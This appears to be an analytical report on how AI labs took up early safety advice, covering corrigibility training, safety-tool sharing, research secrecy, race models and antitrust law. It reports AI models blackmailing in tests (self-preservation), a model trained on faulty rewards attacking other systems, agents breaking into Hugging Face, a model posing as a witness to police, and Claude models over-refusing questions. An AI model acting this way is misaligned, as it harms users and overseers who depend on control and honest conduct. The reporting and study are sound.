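The researchers first found, to their surprise, that training on thousands of examples of a model declining to misbehave hardly helped, even though the situations were very similar to the tests. Examples that included the reasons for declining helped much more. To produce these, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to leave final decisions to humans, while it wrote its answers, and removed the instructions before training.

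The last row is more important. In those examples, the human faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on imitations of the tests. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The crucial step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

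In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, such improvements survived later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and so did not teach it how to behave as an agent. They think that in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had read, including science fiction in which AI systems turn on people. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, the model was largely continuing a familiar kind of story, even though its written reasoning looked like that of an agent protecting its goal.

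Anthropic's summary, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of cases. The score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 than for later models, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained the same way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Despite its perfect score, Haiku 4.5 later posed as a witness in a tip to the police.

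### Whether a trained disposition is enough

As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have reinterpreted the recommendation to research AI that accepts correction and shutdown. They kept its purpose, and OpenAI kept the term "corrigibility", but instead of looking for an agent with no incentive to resist, they train models to be less likely to resist. The evidence of adoption is stronger for Anthropic, which describes its experiments and what it changed in its released models. Google DeepMind adopted the recommendation in its original sense, since Orseau and Everitt both worked on the formal problem there, though their papers concern simplified agents and not Gemini.

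An early adviser would object that training doesn't guarantee that a system will accept correction. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, and tests may not distinguish such a system from one that doesn't want to resist. Kutasov and colleagues accept much of this. They write that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose catastrophic action on its own, and that their methods may work less well on more capable models. They also warn that training directly on a test can hide a problem without fixing it.

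The labs can argue strongly that the formal proposals never fitted the systems they build. To use utility indifference, a developer needs the agent's normal utility function *Uₙ*, and nobody can write one down for a language model or identify where in its weights the correction *f* should go. The proposals did not provide a general guarantee even for their own simplified agents. Soares and colleagues expected this, and thought the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like theirs. If the labs had waited for a proof, their models would still have the blackmail rates of 2025.

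But the reply is less convincing for models that get more of their training from reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on exercises with such rewards later attacked other systems in simulations. That model is closer to the agent that worried the early advisers than to a model that imitates science fiction. Labs are also training more of their models on long tasks with measurable results.

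The theory also helps labs decide what to test. AI agents now start other agents and leave programs running. A model could pass every blackmail test, stop as soon as somebody told it to, and still leave those agents and programs running. Soares and colleagues proved that utility indifference has this flaw, and a lab can check a model for it without knowing the model's utility function.

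## Sharing safety tools while withholding capabilities research

Some early advisers wanted AI developers to share safety work, even with competitors, and to hold back work that mainly makes AI more capable. They wanted safety work shared because a good way to train models to accept correction protects only one lab's users unless other labs learn it too. The leading labs now do a fair amount of both. But they became secretive about their training methods at about the time those methods became valuable, and safety research has proved hard to separate from capabilities research.

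### Differential progress

The advice rests on the idea that the order of discoveries matters more than their speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the term "differential intellectual progress" for prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it, so that developers know how to make a superhuman AI safe before they know how to build one.

Suppose safety research needs ten more years at its present pace and capabilities research needs eight. AGI would arrive two years too early. If researchers publish everything and both fields go 25 percent faster, safety research finishes in 8 years and capabilities research in 6.4, so AGI still comes first. If researchers share only safety work and only that field speeds up, both finish in 8 years.

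It is often unclear which kind of progress reduces risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which could make AGI more dangerous by letting it reach more machines, or less dangerous by being more resistant to attack.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treated openness as several separate choices. He thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it is capable. He was more worried about sharing code and algorithms. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race to build advanced AI becomes closer. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to install once the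 AI works. A team that is a year ahead can install it and stay ahead, but a team three months ahead loses its lead.

OpenAI wrote a similar distinction into its Charter in 2018. It published most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in withholding capabilities research. At the "token" level of closure on his 2017 scale, researchers can keep a discovery unpublished, but somebody always objects that another team will publish it within six months. At the "improving" level, a group inside the project keeps code and ideas secret with its leaders' support. At the "adequate" level, everyone on the project agrees with the secrecy and learns only what they need to know. He thought if a careful project's key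 ideas leaked, others could build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour.

### The case for open development

Other advisers wanted AGI itself to be open. Goertzel and Pitt argued for developing safe AGI as open-source software instead of regulating it, while Bill Hibbard favoured both open source and regulation. A common reason was fear of concentrated power. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna thought it reasonable to worry about a few developers controlling AGI and choosing its values, and noted that safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be. OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

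Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he objected that some future technology may favour attack over defence, in which case the danger grows with the number of people who have it. He also considered a compromise in which a developer is open while AI is weak and closes when it becomes dangerous. This would keep the early benefits of openness, but a developer that can close whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI later roughly followed this compromise.

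### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. It released a much smaller version first, then larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, explains that the gaps between versions gave researchers time to analyse risks and benefits. The table shows each version's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and how credible people found its writing in a survey by Cornell University.

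| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector also recognised only about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

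OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a practical detection system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are synthetic and a detector misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It flags 95 synthetic articles and 495 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles are human-written. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it flags nearly all the synthetic articles and about ten human ones.

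After nine months OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know about every threat. Many academics had thought the precaution unnecessary from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

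GPT-2 is a weak example of withholding capabilities research. OpenAI published a paper about the model while holding back the model itself. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to provide a full test case. OpenAI's approach did have some influence, since Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did something similar with their own models.

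In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of gradual release. The episode is weak evidence about whether caution is misplaced for stronger models. OpenAI has kept the weights of its leading models private since GPT-3 in 2020.

### When safety research adds capability

MIRI adopted a much stricter rule. It announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

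MIRI could not predict which of its ideas would help other people build more capable AI. It compared safety research to two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so users know how large an error can be, but it does not make ordinary calculations faster. If safety research is like that, researchers should share it widely. Probability theory cannot classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to developing machine learning. Safety research of that sort could speed up progress in capabilities years later.

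The policy was also meant to help researchers think more freely. MIRI's researchers reported that they did so at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider the consequences of publishing each idea.

The obvious drawback was that MIRI withheld the safety research that Bostrom wanted developers to share. MIRI thought little was lost, because its early ideas were too confused to help many people and working machine learning researchers did not use its theories. Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their alignment research had failed, so MIRI never publicly faced the hardest decision under its policy, which would have been whether to share a safety method that worked but also made AI more capable.

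In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published joint research on learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the system worked out from their choices what to reward. The researchers wanted to teach an agent goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues praised the collaboration as an example for other organisations.

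OpenAI later used the same basic method to make GPT-3 follow instructions and to train ChatGPT. The method made language models less likely to produce harmful text and far more useful, which helped start the commercial race that the early advisers had feared. MIRI's rule might have kept the method secret, but other developers would then have had to find their own way to make models do what people want. They might have released less controllable models in the meantime.

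### Secrecy since GPT-4

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it described the model's size and architecture. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the training method, data and computing power. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In an interview with The Verge that month, Sutskever said competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected safety to become more important.

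Other labs are similarly secretive. Anthropic has not published the size of its Claude models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers also told the newspaper that it was difficult to publish results that made Gemini look bad, and that the company had blocked a paper about a vulnerability in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

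As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the advice to withhold capabilities research, at least for the architecture and training of their leading models. Withholding research counts as adoption whatever the motive, including commercial secrecy. The evidence is unusually good because anyone can see what a technical report leaves out.

But commercial secrecy differs from what the early advisers had in mind. A company keeps secret whatever would help its rivals or embarrass it, which can include safety findings. The advisers also wanted a careful project to use its lead to work on safety, whereas a company may use its lead to release a better product sooner.

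Secrecy may also delay competitors only briefly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but hid the model's full written reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky's imagined objector, who says that somebody else will publish in six months, was about right in this case. But Bostrom's argument was about the final stage of a race, when even a few months might matter.

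### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights shares the capability itself, even if it never explains how it trained the model, and it cannot undo the release. Meta ignored the advice to withhold when it released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. Like earlier supporters of open-source AGI, it argued that wide access would spread power and let more people find flaws.

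Google DeepMind's Gemma models are open too, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold. This was a more direct test than any OpenAI described for GPT-2, because it measured what a skilled attacker might do with the weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still kept their leading models closed.

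Open weights also help outsiders do safety research, such as the *AuditBench* experiments on Llama and studies of Gemma with Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Strictly following the advice to withhold capabilities research makes the advice to share safety tools harder to follow, because outsiders can study a closed model only in the ways its owner permits.

### From Safety Gym to Inspect and Petri

The labs began sharing safety software early. DeepMind published the code for *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017, and OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. In Safety Gym, simulated robots have to reach a place, press a button or push a box without hitting obstacles. The software counts rewards and harmful events separately, and the agent should maximise its average reward while keeping the average number of harmful events below a limit.

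Scoring the task and safety separately makes it easier to see which one a robot failed at. If a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each collision, ten quick deliveries with 40 collisions score 60, while five slow ones without collisions score 50. A single score favours the reckless robot, but that robot would fail if there were a separate limit of five collisions. OpenAI's researchers tested several standard algorithms and found that one designed to respect such limits often exceeded them, while simpler methods did better.

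Today's shared tools are for language models. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 as free software for writing and running tests. Each test has tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a scoring method. In a cybersecurity test, the model might get a simulated computer and hacking tools, and pass if it finds a hidden code. Because the three parts of a test are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on another company's model without rewriting them. METR has replaced its own testing software with Inspect.

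Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate a different part of model testing. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an employee discovering fraud. One AI model then plays the users and simulates the tools for the model being tested, and a third model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. In its first trial of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 models from several companies with 111 such descriptions. Petri builds on the UK institute's tool Inspect, and the institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

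A lab gives up little by sharing testing software, because the software doesn't reveal much about how to train a model. Sharing the tests themselves is harder, because public tests can end up in training data. A good score may then mean only that the model has seen similar cases.

### Sharing between rivals

Some information is too sensitive to publish but still useful to other labs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to share such information. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum also set up a safety research fund with an initial $10 million, a tiny fraction of what its members spend on AI.

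In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger public safety. For example, if one lab discovers a way around its safeguards against biological weapons, it can warn the others before attackers try the same method on their models. The agreement applies the early advice more narrowly, because members share this information with a small group of large companies rather than with every AI developer. The Forum does not publish what its members exchange, so outsiders can see little of how the agreement works in practice.

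In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could study the underlying model. They published their results in August.

- Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with serious harm, including planning terrorist attacks.
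- Anthropic also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered or agreed with users too readily.
- OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, but less good than o3 at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.
- On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often and made more mistakes.

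Both companies published findings that made their own models look worse than a competitor's, though they had little commercial reason to. The last result also shows why a second set of tests is useful. The Claude models gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's but refused more often, so a lab's preference would have depended on which of the two it counted.

The exercise was limited to models the companies had already released, so no launch depended on the results, and each company chose which of its tests to run. The companies also remained rivals. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken Anthropic's rule against using Claude to build competing products.

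### What the labs keep back

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the advice to share safety tools, but they share much more about how to find problems than about how they fix them in their leading models. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, is a partial exception. It describes training examples, used mostly on older models, in enough detail for another lab to try the same approach. A full account of how a lab makes its newest model safe would reveal much of how it trains that model, which would help competitors build a better product.

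Labs also publish only part of their test results. System cards usually summarise tests for biological or cyber danger without printing the questions and answers, which is sensible because a detailed record could help an attacker. But outsiders cannot tell how much a lab leaves out for safety and how much to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI's right to approve what testers publish about their pre-release work makes this even harder to judge.

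The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but that they made up only about 2 percent of all AI research in that period, even under a broad definition that included work on fairness and privacy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked only at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024, or fewer than three a month combined. Because these counts cover only published work, a lab whose count falls may be doing less safety research or just publishing less of it.

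## Why labs took up some recommendations and not others

At least five things could explain why labs took up some recommendations and not others. The advice may have helped them sell products, or suited the technology they ended up building. Some of the people who gave it went to work at the labs. Labs may also have adopted recommendations that put them at little disadvantage to rivals, or done what the law required. A lab can follow the early advice and serve its business at the same time, for example by giving away testing software while keeping its training methods secret.

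Each explanation predicts a different pattern of adoption. In the table, "yes" means the explanation predicts that labs would adopt a recommendation as written, "weaker" that they would change or dilute it, and "no" that they would not adopt it.

| Recommendation | Record by December 2026 | Commercial use | Changed technology | People | Rivalry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mindset | Reinterpreted | Weaker | Weaker | No | Weaker | No |
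| Review boards | Reinterpreted | No | Weaker | No | Weaker | Weaker |
| Boxing | Reinterpreted for tests, ignored for products | No | Yes | Weaker | Weaker for tests, no for products | No |
| Transparency tools | Adopted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrigibility research | Reinterpreted; adopted at Google DeepMind | Weaker | Weaker | Yes at Google DeepMind | Weaker | No |
| Sharing safety tools | Adopted | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

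Anyone who writes such predictions in 2026 already knows the outcome, so counting matches proves little. The details and the timing are better evidence.

### A safety method that improved the product

The best case for commercial use is learning from human preferences. In the 2017 experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind, where people chose between pairs of clips, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used a neural network to estimate a reward for every step. Adding these up gave each clip a total, *R₁* or *R₂*. The researchers assumed that a person would prefer the first clip with probability

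*P* = exp(*R₁*) / (exp(*R₁*) + exp(*R₂*))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the person would be expected to choose the first clip about 73 percent of the time. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the first total relative to the second. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's estimates as its reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

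Training with human feedback turned out to be worth a great deal of money. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted a technique that did more for users than a hundredfold increase in size. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes it as a key method for training large language models.

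Commercial use also explains why OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to accept correction without waiting for a mathematical guarantee. Customers want a model that stops when they tell it to. They also want agents that can reach the internet, so labs do not isolate their products from it. But commercial use is a poor explanation for why labs developed transparency tools for years with little to sell, and why they shared safety tools that competitors can use for free.

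A reputation for safety may also attract customers and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and a careful company can succeed commercially. The value of such a reputation may well explain some of Anthropic's interpretability work. But if reputation counts as a commercial use, almost any safety measure has one, and commercial use no longer helps predict which measures a lab will choose.

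### Language models and the return of the reward-maximiser

The change in technology is one reason labs train their models to accept correction instead of building in utility indifference, and why they review models after training. Interpretability tools, by contrast, were designed for neural networks from the start, and researchers could carry much of the work over from image networks to language models.

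Labs could have followed the recommendation to box AI systems, or isolate them from the outside world. A language model is software on a company's own computers, and isolating it is no harder than isolating the agents imagined in early safety papers. ChatGPT ran without web access for its first four months, until OpenAI connected it to the web to make it more useful.

AI systems have since become more like what the early advisers had in mind. Amodei used to think a pause was premature. Ball (2026), summarising Amodei's September essay in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, writes that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into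 Hugging Face.

Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that labs now train agents with reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed possible in theory that such agents would undermine human control and hide the evidence, and he thinks the recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

Changes in technology only partly explain which advice labs followed. The advice about reward-maximising agents became relevant again when labs began training such agents at scale, but it took accidents to make the labs act on it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. It made monitoring of reinforcement learning compulsory, and Anthropic introduced stricter sandboxes, in the second half of 2026, after models had attacked real systems.

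### Where the advisers went

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, and four of them later held senior posts at leading AI companies. Two workshops held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, give a wider sample. *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy* (Duettmann, 2017) lists 22 participants at the first workshop, in August 2017, including three from OpenAI or Google Brain. The list that Duettmann and colleagues published for the second, in 2018, has 51 participants, including six from OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. The table follows some of these people.

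| Person | Link to the early advice | Post at the time | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | *Concrete Problems* | Google Brain | OpenAI; chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | *Concrete Problems* | Google Brain | OpenAI; interpretability research lead at Anthropic |
| John Schulman | *Concrete Problems* | OpenAI | Anthropic; chief scientist of Thinking Machines |
| Paul Christiano | *Concrete Problems* | Berkeley | OpenAI; US government; OpenAI's nonprofit board |
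| Jacob Steinhardt | *Concrete Problems* | Stanford | Berkeley; cofounder of Transluce |
| Tom Brown | Both workshops | Google Brain | OpenAI; cofounder of Anthropic |
| Melody Guan | Both workshops | Google Brain, then Stanford | OpenAI |
| Durk Kingma | 2017 workshop | OpenAI | Google; Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | 2017 workshop | Future of Humanity Institute | OpenAI, until 2024 |
| Catherine Olsson | 2018 workshop | Google Brain | Anthropic |
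| Geoffrey Irving | 2018 workshop | OpenAI | DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | 2018 workshop | Future of Humanity Institute | OpenAI; UK AI Security Institute |

These careers match the record of adoption rather well. Olah took his interpretability research from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, which now uses interpretability tools more than any other lab. Google DeepMind, where Laurent Orseau and Tom Everitt worked, adopted corrigibility research in its original sense. Yudkowsky and Soares stayed at MIRI, and Yampolskiy remained an academic. The labs adopted weaker versions of the safety mindset and the review boards that these outsiders had recommended.

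Labs hire people to do work they already want done, so they may have hired some advisers because they already agreed with them. Employing an adviser also doesn't guarantee that a lab will follow the advice. János Kramár, who co-wrote the containment guidelines, works at Google DeepMind, which sells agents that browse the web. Amodei runs his own lab, which still gave up its unconditional safety commitment.

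Christiano's return to OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate these causes. He had led alignment research there and later safety work at a US government AI centre, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, while writing that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control acceptable. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. An agreement with California's attorney general required OpenAI to add such a director within a year, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who oppose the company's restructuring. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, so it may reflect that requirement as well as any willingness to listen to critics.

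### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, shows how rivalry could make even well-meaning developers careless. Each team in the model has a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

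Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, an enmity of 1, and knowledge of each other's capabilities. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. Its rival can then choose 0.25, score 0.35 and win. The rival accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, because the rival would then have to give up all safety just to tie. The leader then wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

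In general, a leader that knows both capabilities chooses

*s* = (*c₁* − *c₂*) / *e*

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With the same capabilities and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.5. The rival could overtake it only with a safety level below 0.3, which is worth less than 0.3 to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the rival doesn't try. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

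More information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams know only that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they then learn both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Without the information, a team has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a sure loss of safety. With it, a leader with a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. In three races out of four the lead is less than 0.5, so the leader chooses a lower safety level than it would have without the information.

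Adding teams also raises the risk of disaster. In the version without information, teams choose a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams. If *μ* = *e*, four teams would choose 0.25 and face a 75 percent chance of disaster.

If rivalry explains the labs' choices, we would expect them to keep the safety measures that barely slow them down and weaken the rest, much as the containment researchers forecast for AI boxes. This explanation fits the record best. Labs publish interpretability research but do not use the slower, readable designs. They have boards, but executives can often override the boards' decisions. Anthropic's current policy also resembles the model, because its promise to delay is weakest in a close race with a careless rival.

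The model leaves out some important things. It assumes a single winner, whereas several labs now sell comparable AI systems. It also assumes that safety work always slows a lab down, but learning from human preferences is a large exception. The sharing of safety tools is harder to explain with this model, since a lab that cared only about winning would share nothing useful. But labs mostly share testing software, and giving it away does them little harm.

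### OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In a two-team race, keeping this promise would leave only one team, which would have no reason to cut corners.

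In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter's clause on stepping aside as one way the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to remove the incentive to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Its new statement of principles, published in April 2026, does not mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Instead, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise.

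An OpenAI prediction cited by Christiano suggests that the clause's two-year window may have opened. It says that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, though that is not the same as AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But the clause applies only if another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI decides whether a project is close enough and shares its values, and it has never publicly named one that qualifies.

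So far, the rivalry explanation has passed this test. OpenAI kept competing and stopped mentioning the promise as AGI came closer. But a company that judges for itself whether its promise applies can let the promise lapse without clearly breaking it, so nobody can identify when competition overrode it.

### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

People inside the labs now blame rivalry too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei, Olah and Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*.

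In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants labs to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, but it did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

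Some of OpenAI's actions in the autumn count against a simple version of the rivalry explanation. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that the company ruled out listing its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. In November it let outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic also disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). None of these steps required a rival to move first. However, OpenAI had just suffered serious security failures, and its main competitors had said publicly that they wanted to slow down too.

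OpenAI also proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. Its chief scientist has already published the company's scores. In the race model, showing rivals how close they are makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model cannot make agreements, and real labs would struggle to agree on a limit without a way to measure who had reached it. Whether publishing the scores helps or harms therefore depends on whether the labs then reach an agreement.

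### Antitrust law

Such an agreement may be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to make their products worse or to improve them more slowly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the labs that working together on safety would attract regulators' attention. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

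Amodei's September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

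On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making subscriptions less valuable, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

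The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety. Posner or Wilson, who wanted public bodies to have the final say, might have agreed. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit gives labs a reason to be careful about what they say to one another, including about safety, but it did not stop OpenAI from proposing shared limits in November.

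### Disclosure laws

Other laws turn some of the labs' voluntary practices into duties. The main duties in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The lower threshold in OpenAI's framework for legal compliance comes from the law's definition of a catastrophe.

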